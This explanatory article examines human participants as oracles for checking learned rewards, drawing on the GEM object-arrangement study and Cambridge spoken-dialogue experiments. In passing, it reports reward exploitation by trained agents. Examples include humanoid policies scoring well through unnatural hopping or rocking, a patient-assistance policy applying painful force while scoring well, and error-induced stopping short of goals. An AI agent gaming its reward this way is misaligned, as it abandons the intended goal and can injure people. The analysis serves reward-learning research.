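# Human subjects as oracles for checking a learned reward against the intended goal in simulated tasks

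## What it means to use a person as an oracle for a learned reward

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants done from examples and answers, instead of being given the goal as a formula. As it learns, the system sends questions to an oracle and treats the oracle's answers as correct. In most experiments the oracle is a short program that contains the goal. In some it is a person, who looks at a situation the system has produced and says whether it is acceptable. Using a person instead of a program changes what an experiment can test.

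### Why a reward may have to be learned

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, by scoring what it does. A reward function computes the scores from the states the agent reaches and the actions it takes, and training pushes the agent towards a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as high a total as possible. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that write reward functions automatically, gives a simple example. A designer wants a robot arm to pick up a cube and hold it at a given height for two seconds. This is the intended goal, the condition the person wants satisfied, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward function is only a means of getting the agent to that goal, and it adds three terms, for reaching the cube, lifting it and keeping hold of it.

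Writing such sums by hand is slow work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports explanations of how the rewards in eight publications on autonomous driving were designed, and all eight describe some form of trial and error. The finished reward can still fail to capture the intended goal. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated human-shaped robot, comes with ready-made rewards for walking and crawling. In the tests of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on these rewards, but raters found the movement unnatural in all nine. Two policies that the researchers scripted reached similar scores, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons, calls this kind of behaviour reward exploitation.

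The alternative is a learned reward, which is a function fitted to data to score states or behaviour by how well they serve the goal. The data may be demonstrations, in which an expert performs the task, or comparisons, in which somebody picks the better of two clips. A person no longer has to write the reward as a formula, but an agent can still exploit the learned reward by reaching states that score highly without meeting the intended goal.

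One reason is that a demonstration rarely settles what the goal was. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an expert who places a triangle beside a circle and a square. It lists four goals that could explain the move, including "close to both shapes" and "right of the circle and left of the square". Two simpler readings, "near the circle" and "left of the square", also fit the demonstration. If the square is then moved to the far side of the scene, an agent with the first reading puts the triangle next to the circle, while an agent with the second may put it anywhere to the left of the square, even far from the circle. The new layout is a test environment, a setting that was not used in training and is used to check the learned reward.

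More data of the same kind may not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well. This is harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result for the user's purpose, such as the same best policy. The triangle example fails this condition once the layout changes, because two rewards that agree on the demonstration send the triangle to different places. The learner needs another source of information to tell them apart.

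### Queries and the oracles that answer them

A query is a state, a clip or a pair of clips that the learner shows the oracle for a verdict. In the simplest kind, the learner presents a state as satisfying the intended goal and asks whether it is acceptable. For the triangle, a useful query would show it well to the left of the square and far from the circle. Acceptance would rule out "near the circle" as the intended goal, while rejection would show that being left of the square is not enough.

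A simulated oracle is a program that answers from a goal or reward the experimenter has written down. For a state s it computes

O(s) = 1 if s satisfies the goal, and O(s) = 0 otherwise.

The program that stands in for a person is usually simple. In the simulation that Netanyahu and colleagues built, two objects count as "close" when they are less than 2.5 units apart (a circle there has a radius of 0.8), so a program can answer by measuring one distance. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) defines an "acceptable" function of a state and an action, which returns 0 if the action is acceptable and 1 if it is not. The program accepts any action whose value lies within a fixed margin of the best action's value. The basic simulated teacher of Lee and colleagues compares two clips by adding up the true reward over each and picks the one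 with the larger sum. A scripted check is similar code used at a different moment, to test automatically whether a final state meets a written success condition.

Simulated oracles are popular largely because they are convenient. *CueLearner* (2025), a study of learning from relative feedback, describes human annotators as impractical for the number of experiments and repeated runs it required, and uses real people only in a final navigation experiment. Lee and colleagues also favor simulated oracles on principle, because when the oracle is a program, the experimenter knows the true reward and can measure exactly how well the trained agent performs on it. Experimenters have no such access to a person's reward function, if people have one.

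A human oracle is a person who answers the same queries in the program's place. In the simplest model, the person returns O(s) except for two kinds of error. The person accepts a state that does not satisfy the goal with probability a (a false acceptance) and rejects a state that does satisfy it with probability r (a false rejection). The simulated oracle is the special case a = r = 0. Some programs that imitate human error simplify further, as in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), where one of the scripted users flips each accept-or-reject label with a single fixed probability. This makes a and r equal, though there is no particular reason a person's two rates should be.

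Error rates can also be substantial. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* that conventional methods assume an infallible oracle. The crowd workers they hired to sort short texts into categories were right between 56% and 79% of the time on average, depending on the dataset. Sorting film plots by genre differs from judging where a triangle sits, so these figures are a weak guide to error rates in a simulated task, but they do suggest that zero is a poor default assumption.

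### Three set-ups under one word

Totakura and colleagues use "oracle", "labeler", "annotator" and "user" interchangeably, but say so. Elsewhere, "oracle" refers to three arrangements that support different conclusions.

When the oracle is a program that contains the goal, an experiment tests whether the learning algorithm can recover a known goal from correct answers, and how many answers it needs. This is useful because a method that fails with perfect answers is unlikely to work with worse ones. But the experiment does not test whether people could have given those answers.

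When a person replaces the program and is told the experimenter's goal, the experiment also tests whether people can apply a stated goal to what they see on a screen. Netanyahu and colleagues used participants this way, and *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) gave paid users randomly generated goals before they talked to a dialogue system. Because the goal is defined independently of the person, O(s) is defined too, and the experimenter can compare each human answer with it and count false acceptances and false rejections.

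In the remaining set-up, the person judges by their own goal. This is closest to the purpose of reward learning, which is to find out what someone wants. The experimenter can test whether people are satisfied with the result, answer consistently and agree with one another, but cannot calculate an error rate, because there is no O(s) to compare the answers with. If someone accepts a state on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday, they may have made a mistake by their own standards or changed their mind, and the experimenter cannot tell which from the record.

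*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explicit values, which a person can write down as a reward function, from implicit values, which show only in the person's answers. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey that covers dialogue systems, makes a similar distinction between simulated users, recruited subjects with artificial tasks, and actual users with their own tasks. It rates measurements on actual users as the most reliable. Such measurements are the best evidence of whether a system serves people, but they are weak evidence of whether any single verdict was mistaken.

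*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) shows how much instructions can affect agreement between annotators. Three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and its members agreed with each other 74% of the time on average. The second applied detailed written criteria and reached 94%. The third was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech but was given only a short definition, and agreement was 73%. Röttger and colleagues observe that a disagreement in the first group may be an error or a sincere difference of belief, and that without a specified truth there is no way to tell which.

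The result for the third group suggests that a sentence of instruction may not be enough to create the told-the-goal set-up. Suppose an experimenter tells a participant that two objects should be "close", the code draws the line at 2.5 units, and the participant accepts a pair at 2.6. This counts as a false acceptance, even though the participant applied the ordinary meaning of "close" correctly. Marking answers right or wrong makes sense only to the extent that the person was given the same goal that the code checks.

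The opposite confusion is to treat a written reward as the correct answer when people are judging by their own standards. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips from simulated tasks, with each clip's total reward shown above it. In comparisons of the kind the researchers illustrate, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect to a person watching it. Scoring these answers against the written reward would count them as errors, even if the purpose was to learn what people like.

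*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes both sorts of question. Two of its authors rated recordings of robots for completion (whether the task was achieved) and naturalness (whether it was achieved the way the rater expected). Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion, which refers to a task description both raters share, but only at 0.54 for naturalness, which refers to each rater's own expectations. Two raters are very few, but the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment with the Twitter posts.

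### Training a reward and checking one

A person's verdict on a state can be used to train the learned reward or to check it. In training, the algorithm adds the state to its examples of good or bad outcomes and adjusts the reward to fit. When the verdict is used as a check, the reward has already been produced and stays unchanged, and the verdict counts as evidence for or against it.

Checking a reward should take less work than learning it. Brown and colleagues compare checking to a driving test, which establishes whether someone can drive without reconstructing everything they know. In their test, the human questions the robot instead of being questioned, and the human's values are the standard. The test should be as short as possible while keeping both the probability that a misaligned robot passes and the probability that an aligned one fails below chosen limits. They prove that a fixed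 number of queries can be enough to test idealised agents, whereas the number needed to learn the reward grows logarithmically.

The method of Netanyahu and colleagues uses each answer both to check a proposed reward and to add a training example. If the oracle accepts a state, the algorithm keeps the newly proposed reward and adds the state to its good examples. If the oracle rejects the state, the algorithm drops the proposed reward and adds the state to its bad examples. This uses answers efficiently, but a reward that fits the answers it was trained on has not been tested independently. Someone still has to test it afterwards, with new queries or in a test environment.

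A separate human check is limited because people can judge only what they can see. The completion ratings in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* correlated well with the benchmark's own scores on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks (0.78), but poorly on Assistax, where a robot assists a patient (0.36), and on HumanoidBench (0.26). One Assistax policy for scratching an itch scored well on the environment's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, a force that would cause severe pain but is hard to see in a video. On HumanoidBench, though, there is a decent case that the raters were right and the score was wrong. A low correlation between human ratings and scripted scores shows that at least one of them is wrong, and finding out which requires looking at individual cases.

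### Two worked calculations

Suppose both error rates are 5% and errors are independent. The probability that 30 answers are all correct is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, so an algorithm that treats every answer as correct will accept at least one wrong answer 79% of the time, even from a fairly careful person. The expected number of errors is 1.5, and the chance of two or more is 45%. For a 90% chance of getting all 30 right, a person would need an error rate of roughly 0.35%.

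If three people answer each query and their errors are independent, taking the majority answer reduces a 5% error rate to 0.7%, and the chance of any error in 30 verdicts drops to about 20%. But people tend to make the same mistakes. In one of the datasets of Totakura and colleagues, ten annotators sorted 3,000 news items with an average accuracy of 74%. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all ten got wrong would have been at most about 0.004, but the actual number was 89. One of these items reported that currency traders had turned pessimistic about the dollar. Nine annotators filed it under business and one under sport, while the official category was world news. Many readers will agree with the nine, and the official answer can itself be wrong.

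The other calculation gives the probability that an accepted reward is right. Suppose an algorithm proposes 100 rewards, of which 20 are right, and the oracle judges one state for each, with a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 5%. The oracle accepts 18 of the 20 right proposals and 4 of the 80 wrong ones, so an accepted proposal is right in 18 cases out of 22, or 82% of the time. The false acceptance rate matters more here because wrong proposals are so much more common. Halving it raises the figure to 90%, whereas halving the false rejection rate raises it only to 83%. If only 5 of the 100 proposals were right, an accepted one would be right slightly less than half the time.

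The figure of 82% also assumes that every wrong reward produces a state that fails the goal, because the oracle sees only the state and not the reward. If 30% of the wrong rewards instead produce a state that satisfies the goal, the oracle will accept about 24 of the 80 wrong proposals, most of them through correct verdicts on the state, and only 42% of accepted proposals will be right. A perfect oracle would raise this to just 45%. For example, if the learner shows a triangle that is both near the circle and left of the square, an oracle with either goal in mind will accept it, so the acceptance doesn't help determine which goal was intended.

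## Three participants accept or reject arrangements of objects

Netanyahu and colleagues designed their method, Graph-based Equivalence Mappings (GEM), for ambiguous demonstrations like the one with the triangle, the circle and the square. They tested it in Watch&Move, a two-dimensional physics simulation in which an agent moves coloured shapes into a required arrangement. A program answered the queries on eight tasks, and three people answered them on a ninth. How much we can learn from the human study depends on how GEM uses both right and wrong answers.

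### A reward built from pairs of objects

A state in Watch&Move records each object's position, angle, shape and colour. GEM assumes that a goal consists of relations between pairs of objects. It represents the goal as a graph, in which an edge joins two objects if the relation between them matters. The learned reward is an average over the edges:

R(s, G) = (1/|E|) Σ r(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over the edges (i, j) in E

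Here G is the graph, E is its set of edges, |E| is the number of edges and xᵢ is the state of object i. A single neural network computes r for every pair. It has to learn from data which placements of a pair should get a high score, because it has no built-in definition of "close" or "left of". A pair's placement doesn't affect the reward if no edge connects the two objects.

Each edge can also have rotation invariance, scale invariance, or both. Rotation invariance means that only the distance between the two objects matters, so during training GEM rotates one object around the other by a random angle and requires the score to stay the same. Scale invariance means that only the direction matters, so GEM multiplies the distance by a random factor between 0.1 and 10 and requires the same score. An edge with both invariances barely constrains where the two objects are. These changes can produce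 unlimited artificial arrangements from one real arrangement, which is why GEM needs few queries. But the artificial arrangements are misleading if the edge doesn't have the assumed invariance, so GEM has to determine which invariances hold.

The number of possible hypotheses grows quickly with the number of objects. Each pair of objects can have no edge, or an edge with one of four combinations of invariances, which makes five options. Three objects form three pairs, which allow 5³ − 1 = 124 hypotheses, leaving out the empty graph. Four objects form six pairs, which allow 15,624.

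### The first reward, from one demonstration

A planning program produced the demonstrations, which last between 8 and 35 steps. Even in the human study, then, people supplied only verdicts.

GEM gets its first reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. It adapts adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proposed in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. AIRL trains two components against each other. A generator produces behaviour, and a discriminator estimates whether a given step came from the generator or from the demonstration. Inside the discriminator is the function

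f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is the estimated reward, h estimates how much reward will follow from a state, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later reward. As the generator improves, the discriminator can keep telling the two apart only by refining g, which ends up high on the states that the demonstration visits. Netanyahu and colleagues let the generator use the simulator to look one step ahead and favour moves that lead to a high h.

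The resulting reward fits the demonstration well, but training penalises states that don't appear in the demonstration. Fu and colleagues showed that AIRL's rewards can still work after a change in dynamics (how the environment responds to actions). Watch&Move instead changes where the objects start. In the test environments, an agent using only the first reward failed to reach the goal.

### The query loop

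GEM now moves the objects to the demonstration's final arrangement and begins its queries. Its initial hypothesis links every pair of objects and assumes no invariances. GEM keeps three sets of states. The regression set contains the demonstration's states, each with its score from the first reward. The positive set starts with only the demonstration's final state, and the negative set starts empty.

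GEM begins each round by proposing a single change. On three-object tasks, it switches an invariance on or off with probability 0.2 and otherwise changes the graph. On four-object tasks, the two are equally likely. A graph change adds or removes an edge with equal probability, but GEM never removes the last edge.

GEM then refits the reward as if the proposal were true, using 5,000 updates of the network. The refit minimises the sum of two losses:

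L_reg = average of (R(Φ(s)) − r)² over the regression set

L_rank = average of max(0, R(Φ(s₋)) − R(Φ(s₊))) over pairs from the negative and positive sets

Φ applies the random rotations and rescalings that the proposed invariances allow. The regression loss pushes the scores of each state in the regression set and all its supposed equivalents towards a particular number. The ranking loss only penalizes rejected states that score above accepted ones.

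To test the proposal, GEM looks for a state that separates the new reward from the old one. Among the states it can reach from the current arrangement, it picks the one that maximises

R_new(s) − 0.2 R_old(s)

GEM moves the objects into the new arrangement and asks the oracle whether the state is acceptable. If the oracle accepts it, GEM keeps the proposal and adds the state to the positive set and to the regression set, where it gets the same score as the demonstration's final state. If the oracle rejects it, GEM drops the proposal, adds the state to the negative set, and moves the objects back to where they were before the query.

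GEM decides each change to the hypothesis by a single verdict on a single state. It never compares how well competing graphs fit all the answers collected so far.

### Three queries about a triangle

Suppose the intended goal is for the triangle to be less than 2.5 units from the circle, and the square is irrelevant. The demonstration ends with the triangle 2 units to the right of the circle and the square just beyond the triangle. GEM has already dropped the circle–square edge but still has edges from the triangle to both other shapes, with no invariances. For simplicity, let each edge score 1 when its learned relation holds and 0 otherwise.

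GEM proposes dropping the triangle–square edge. If nothing moves, both rewards equal 1 and the query formula gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the square moves far away, the new reward is still 1 but the old one falls to 0.5, so the formula gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. GEM therefore shows the oracle an arrangement with the square far away. The next two proposals work the same way.

| Proposed change | State shown | Value if nothing moves | Value of state shown | Correct verdict |
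|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the triangle–square edge | Square far away, triangle still 2 units right of circle | 0.8 | 0.9 | Accept |
| Add rotation invariance to triangle–circle | Triangle 2 units above circle | 0.8 | 1.0 | Accept |
| Add scale invariance to triangle–circle | Triangle 6 units above circle | 0.8 | 1.0 | Reject |

After three correct answers, GEM reaches the right hypothesis of one edge and rotation invariance. Netanyahu and colleagues' published example queries follow this pattern. GEM placed the irrelevant object far from the others when it removed an edge, and moved one object around the other at nearly the same distance when it added rotation invariance.

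The subtracted term matters because the objects start out in an acceptable arrangement. Without it, GEM could drop the triangle–circle edge and leave the triangle where it was, and a participant would correctly accept the arrangement even though the graph was wrong.

After the queries, GEM has to use its reward in a test environment where the objects start in different places. It searches for the arrangement with the highest learned reward, minus 0.02 for every unit that an object has to move. The researchers then score that arrangement directly, without having an agent push the objects into place:

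R_eval = 1(final state satisfies the goal) − 0.02 × (total distance moved by all objects)

The first term is a scripted check that returns 1 or 0. A correct arrangement that requires 5 units of movement scores 0.90, and an agent that does nothing in an unsolved layout scores 0.

### Where a wrong verdict ends up

If the participant mistakenly accepts the triangle at 6 units on the last query, GEM adds scale invariance to rotation invariance, so its only edge no longer constrains where the triangle goes. The bad state enters both the positive set and the regression set, where it gets a top score. The objects also stay where they are, so the next query starts from an arrangement that does not meet the goal.

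GEM can later propose switching scale invariance off again, and does so in about one round in ten with the published settings and a single edge. But because the mistake is stored, the regression set contains top-scoring examples at both 2 and 6 units when GEM refits the reward with rotation invariance alone. GEM may therefore test the right hypothesis by showing the triangle at 6 units again. A careful participant will reject that state, and GEM will then discard the right hypothesis.

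Even if GEM shows the triangle at 2 units and the repair succeeds, the bad example remains, because the algorithm never deletes a state. A later, correct rejection of the same state does not cancel it either, because the published ranking loss is zero when two states score the same. A reward that gives 2 units and 6 units the same top score therefore satisfies both the mistaken acceptance and the later rejection. The demonstration can partly correct the error. If the triangle passed through a distance of 6 units on its way to the circle, the regression set also holds a lower score for that distance, and the fitted reward will fall between the two scores.

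If uncorrected, the error leads to reward exploitation. In a test environment where the triangle starts 7 units from the circle, the learned reward is equally high at distances of 2 and 6 units, and stopping at 6 saves 4 units of movement. GEM therefore stops the triangle at 6 units and scores −0.02, whereas moving it to 2 units would have scored 0.90.

A false rejection does less damage. If the participant rejects the first state in the table, the one with the distant square, GEM keeps the unnecessary triangle–square edge, moves the square back and adds a valid state to the negative set. From this graph, it will propose dropping the same edge again in about one round in five. Without the edge, the reward depends only on the triangle and the circle, which are placed exactly as in the demonstration's final state. The rejected state and the accepted one must then get the same score, and the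 ranking loss is zero. The stored mistake therefore doesn't penalize the right hypothesis, though it can still distort the reward while the unnecessary edge remains.

Some false rejections do affect the learned reward. If the participant rejects a triangle at 2.4 units, the refit lowers the score at 2.4 to no more than the score at 2, and the learned definition of "close" may become narrower than intended. In the test environment this usually leads to some extra movement, whereas a false acceptance can make the whole task fail. GEM also weights the two verdicts differently by design, since it fits accepted states to a number but only ranks rejected ones.

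If either error occurs in the last few of the 30 queries, GEM has little chance to propose the correction. Recovery is also slower in larger tasks. For example, if GEM has wrongly reduced a four-object graph to one irrelevant edge, five edges are missing, and GEM proposes restoring any particular one of them in about one round in twenty.

### Eight tasks with a simulated oracle

The simulated oracle in the main experiments made no errors, so none of this could happen there. Netanyahu and colleagues ran every method on Tasks 1 to 8 with three random seeds. Each task had one demonstration and one test environment. Some demonstrations included irrelevant objects, and in others a relevant object never moved because it was already in the right place.

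GEM improved greatly on the first reward. In the one run per task that the researchers display, the graphs it inferred contained the correct relations on every task. The invariances were right in most cases. The researchers also applied the reward learned on Task 5 in VirtualHome, a household simulator, where the equivalent task was to lay out a desk for a left-handed person. With this reward, the book, the notepad and the pen ended up in the right places.

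The researchers also removed parts of GEM to see which mattered. GEM succeeded on some of the eight tasks, but not all, when it kept the full graph, used no invariances or left out the old reward when choosing queries. A version with random queries, a full graph and no invariances did not learn a reward that generalised.

The main baseline was ReQueST, an active reward learning method from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). It also failed to generalise, but Netanyahu and colleagues had to change it considerably for the comparison. The original does not use a demonstration, so they first trained its rewards on one. They gave it a network similar to GEM's and replaced its learned model of the environment with the simulator's true physics. They also cut each query to a single state and started each search from the last state sampled.

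Most of these changes should help ReQueST, or at least put it on an equal footing, but it was trained far less than GEM. The adapted ReQueST took 1,000 training steps on the demonstration, then 10 more after every four queries, or about 70 over a run of 30 queries. GEM made 150,000 updates over the same 30 queries. More training might not have made ReQueST succeed, and GEM with random queries failed despite using the same losses as the full method. But the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of GEM's graph and invariances from that of the extra training.

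### Three people on Task 9

The researchers recruited three participants and gave them Task 9, which none of the reported simulated runs used. Each participant knew the true goal and did one run with GEM and one with ReQueST, answering 30 queries in each. A GEM query took about a minute because of the refitting, so a GEM run took roughly half an hour, most of it presumably spent waiting.

Netanyahu and colleagues report that GEM performed well in the test environment within 30 queries and significantly outperformed ReQueST. GEM also found the one relevant relation, between two circles, and correctly treated it as rotation-invariant.

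Thirty yes-or-no answers from a person with no access to the code were enough to get from a reward that fits one demonstration to one that works in a new layout, which is decent evidence that the method can work with people. The result would have been much less useful if the method had needed thousands of answers or failed at the first human mistake.

The comparison with ReQueST is weaker evidence. The researchers plot standard errors across the three participants but report no statistical test. Even a win for GEM with all three would happen by chance one time in eight if the two methods were equally good. The study also covers only one task with one test layout, and the researchers do not say which algorithm the participants used first. The order could matter if participants got better at judging distances with practice or grew tired of it.

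The paper does not report how often the participants wrongly accepted or rejected an arrangement, which is its most important omission. The code that scored the test environment could have checked every verdict, because the participants were judging against a stated goal. Without an error rate, GEM's success could be due to its tolerance of human error or to participants making hardly any errors. If each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 90 GEM answers were right would be about 1%, so GEM would almost certainly have coped with some mistakes. At an error rate of 0.5%, that chance would be 64%, and the study would probably not have tested whether GEM tolerates mistakes.

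It is hard to guess which is closer. GEM's queries are often easy because an irrelevant object moved to the far side of the scene is easy to notice. Rotation queries are harder because the person must judge whether a distance still qualifies when the two objects are at a new angle. Watch&Move's definitions are also stricter than everyday language. "Left of" requires the line between two objects to lie within 18 degrees of horizontal, and a goal that specifies a distance allows an error of half a unit either way, which is less than the radius of a circle. People judging by eye will probably make most of their mistakes near these limits.

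The participants also had no goal of their own to communicate, so the results don't show whether someone with a vague idea of a tidy desk could convey it in 30 verdicts.

### Why the sparsest accepted graph would be fragile with people

With the simulated oracle, the researchers used the accepted reward whose graph had the fewest edges, and broke ties in favour of the graph with the most invariances. With human answers, they used the latest reward GEM had accepted, to make the results "more resilient to the noise in participants' responses".

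The first rule makes sense when every answer is correct, because correct answers can still add unnecessary edges. Suppose GEM has correctly settled on the triangle–circle edge alone and then proposes to restore the triangle–square edge. Write a for the score of the triangle–circle edge and b for that of the triangle–square edge. If refitting leaves the edge scores unchanged, the query maximises

(a + b)/2 − 0.2a = 0.3a + 0.5b

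Both weights are positive, so GEM shows a triangle that is close to both shapes. The triangle satisfies the goal, so the oracle correctly accepts it, and the unnecessary edge returns to the accepted graph. This happens because adding relations makes a hypothesis stricter, and a state that satisfies a stricter hypothesis usually satisfies the real goal too. The latest accepted graph therefore keeps gaining unnecessary edges, and choosing the sparsest accepted graph removes them.

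The same rule would probably be fragile with people. Netanyahu and colleagues report no human run that uses it, so this is an inference from how the rule works. The rule selects the most permissive hypothesis the oracle accepted in the whole history, so one false acceptance can make it select a hypothesis that is too permissive. In the triangle example, one mistaken acceptance gives GEM a graph with one edge and both invariances. No later graph can have fewer edges or more invariances on its single edge, so later correct answers could not displace it.

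As a rough calculation, suppose 10 of the 30 queries test a hypothesis that is too permissive, and the participant has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one. The chance of at least one false acceptance is 40%, and under the sparsest-graph rule any one of them can decide the final result. Under the latest-reward rule, a later proposal can repair the hypothesis. If those 10 queries are spread evenly and each round has a 10% chance of repairing the hypothesis, it is wrong at the end of the run about 14% of the time. This estimate is somewhat low because it ignores the bad examples that stay in the data.

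The paper describes one version of the rule that considers only graphs accepted in recent rounds, which would limit how long a mistake lasts. Task 9 needs only one edge, so no valid graph could be sparser than the correct one. The tie-break could still select the wrong graph, because it would prefer a circle–circle edge with both invariances over the correct edge, which has only rotation invariance.

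Using the latest reward was therefore reasonable for human answers, and it may have understated GEM's performance if the participants made few mistakes. But the human study then differs from the simulated one in the task and the read-out rule as well as the oracle. Running Task 9 with a simulated oracle and the latest-reward rule would have isolated the effect of using people, but the paper reports no such run.

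## Paid users rate whether a dialogue met an assigned goal

The study with three participants did not report how often people misjudge a state when they know the goal. Researchers at the University of Cambridge collected thousands of such judgements between 2011 and 2016, using telephone systems that help callers find a restaurant or a pub. Each paid user received an invented goal, talked to the system and then rated the dialogue as a success or a failure. The researchers had the goal on file, so they could also use a script to check whether the dialogue had met it. The user's rating and the script's result often differed, and the researchers had to choose which one to train the system on.

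### How a call works

For *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues (2011) recruited users through a website where people do small jobs, and paid them $0.20 a call. A program generated the tasks at random from a database of venues. A typical task was to find a pub that allows children and has a TV, and to get its address, phone number and postcode. After each call, the system read out a code that unlocked the feedback form, so nobody could submit a rating without calling. The form asked, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?"

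The part of the system that learns is the dialogue policy, which chooses whether to ask about the price range, offer a venue, confirm a detail and so on. After each dialogue it receives the reward

R = 20 × 1(success) − N

where 1(success) is 1 for a successful dialogue and 0 for a failed one, and N is the number of turns, each turn being one exchange between system and user. A successful dialogue of six turns earns 14 and a failed one earns −6. The researchers fixed this formula in advance. What they varied from one experiment to the next was the source of the success verdict.

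### The forgotten address

*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the user's rating and the scripted check disagree. The user's task was to find an expensive restaurant serving English food and get its phone number and address. The user asked for such a restaurant, and the system offered one called Cote. The user then asked for the phone number, received it and said goodbye. The scripted check marked the dialogue a failure because the system never gave the address, but the user rated it a success.

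The user's rating is a false acceptance when judged by the assigned goal, but the system did everything the user asked for, so by that standard the check produced a false rejection. The question on the form also supports the user's rating, since by the end of the call the user was no longer looking for the address.

For training, it matters whether the system should have acted differently. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) defines success as giving the user all the information they asked for about a venue that meets their constraints. By that definition the user was right, and a penalty would punish the policy because the user forgot to ask. At best, the policy would learn to give addresses that nobody requested. But suppose another user asks for the address, never gets it, and still rates the call a success. The two verdicts are the same as before, but this user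 is wrong by either standard.

Jurčíček and colleagues tried to separate these cases with a third verdict. They paid people to transcribe the calls, used a program to infer from the transcripts what each user had actually asked for, and checked the system's answers against this inferred goal. They also compared the calls with an earlier trial in Cambridge, where a supervisor sat with the users, checked that they followed the task and advised them on how to rate consistently. The table combines results for the three versions of the system they tested, weighted by number of calls.

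| Users | Calls | Rated a success by the user | Success against the assigned goal | Success against the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited online, unsupervised | 923 | 64% | 33% | 49% |
| Recruited in Cambridge, supervised | 408 | 63% | 45% | 46% |

Among the unsupervised users, the success rate based on ratings was 31 percentage points higher than the rate from the assigned-goal check. Scoring the system on what users had asked for closes about half of that gap. In the supervised trial, the two checks produced almost the same success rate, as expected if the unsupervised users had been straying from their tasks. But the supervised users still rated far more dialogues successful than passed either check.

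So forgetting explains only part of the disagreement. When Jurčíček and colleagues inspected 30 rated dialogues, they found that every dialogue users had rated a failure was one, but many of those rated successful should have been rated failures. They concluded that users report a failure only when something has gone seriously wrong. These systems were also unusually bad at recognising speech, with a word error rate above 50% in both trials, so users had more faults to overlook than they would with a better system.

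### Training on the ratings alone

In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) trained a policy directly on users' ratings. The system at first chose its actions at random, and it updated its policy after every call. Over 24 days, 252 people held 2,960 rated dialogues with it. Users pressed 1 if they were satisfied, which the researchers took to mean that the users believed they had completed the assigned task.

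After 680 dialogues, the policy performed about as well as one trained on a simulated user. This was a good result, since the simulator had taken several person-years to build. But when training continued, the success rate rose and fell in a cycle of about 1,500 dialogues instead of levelling off. From around dialogue 1,500, the users' ratings also stopped tracking the scripted check.

Users rated 94% of completed tasks as successes, a false rejection rate of 6% against the assigned goal. They also rated 57% of incomplete tasks as successes, and this false acceptance rate varied with the policy. It was 26% when the system acted at random and 68% for the policy trained on the simulated user.

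Gašić and colleagues suggest that failure is easier to notice when a system behaves irrationally than when it behaves sensibly. Another possible explanation is that a competent system usually supplies what the user requests, so a larger share of its incomplete tasks will be ones where the user forgot to request something. Both effects probably contribute, but the published rates don't show how much each contributes.

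With perfect verdicts, completing the task would add 20 points to the reward. With these ratings, completed tasks earned an average of 0.94 × 20 = 18.8 points before the deduction for turns, and incomplete ones earned 0.57 × 20 = 11.4, a difference of only 7.4. At the error rates for the simulator-trained policy, the difference would be 5.2, so a policy would gain by leaving a task incomplete if this saved six turns. That would seldom be possible, because most dialogues of this kind take only six or seven turns. The more serious problem is that each rating is much weaker evidence of whether the system completed the task.

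In principle, reinforcement learning can cope with random errors in the reward because they average out over enough dialogues, but a system that has to learn from a few hundred calls doesn't have enough. In a simulation, Gašić and colleagues found that giving the policy a wrong reward 30% of the time did far more damage than error rates of up to 50% in understanding the user. Real users' errors are also more harmful than random ones. If people overlook more failures as the system becomes more fluent, the system is rewarded for fluency as well as completion, and extra data won't remove that bias.

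### Keeping only the dialogues where both verdicts agree

The simplest remedy was to discard every dialogue where the rating and the scripted check differed. Gašić and colleagues first tried this on recorded calls, removing 590 of 1,952 dialogues (30%) and keeping 1,362. They then trained one policy on the full set and another on the filtered set. The second did clearly better with a simulated user, despite having less data. This supports the filter, but simulated users never forget part of their task, so the test could not measure how the policies would handle people who do.

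Two years later the group used the filter during live training. Gašić, Breslin and colleagues (2013), in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, collected 1,274 dialogues and kept 1,081 (85%). Learning was smooth, without the earlier cycles. In a final test of about 400 calls per policy, the policy trained on people had a success rate of 96.8%. A policy trained on a simulated user reached 93.5%, and another with ten times as much simulated training reached 91.2%.

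The result is good evidence that training on people can beat training on a simulator. It is weaker evidence that the filter helped, because the researchers also changed the dialogue system and how it explored new actions, and they report no live run without the filter.

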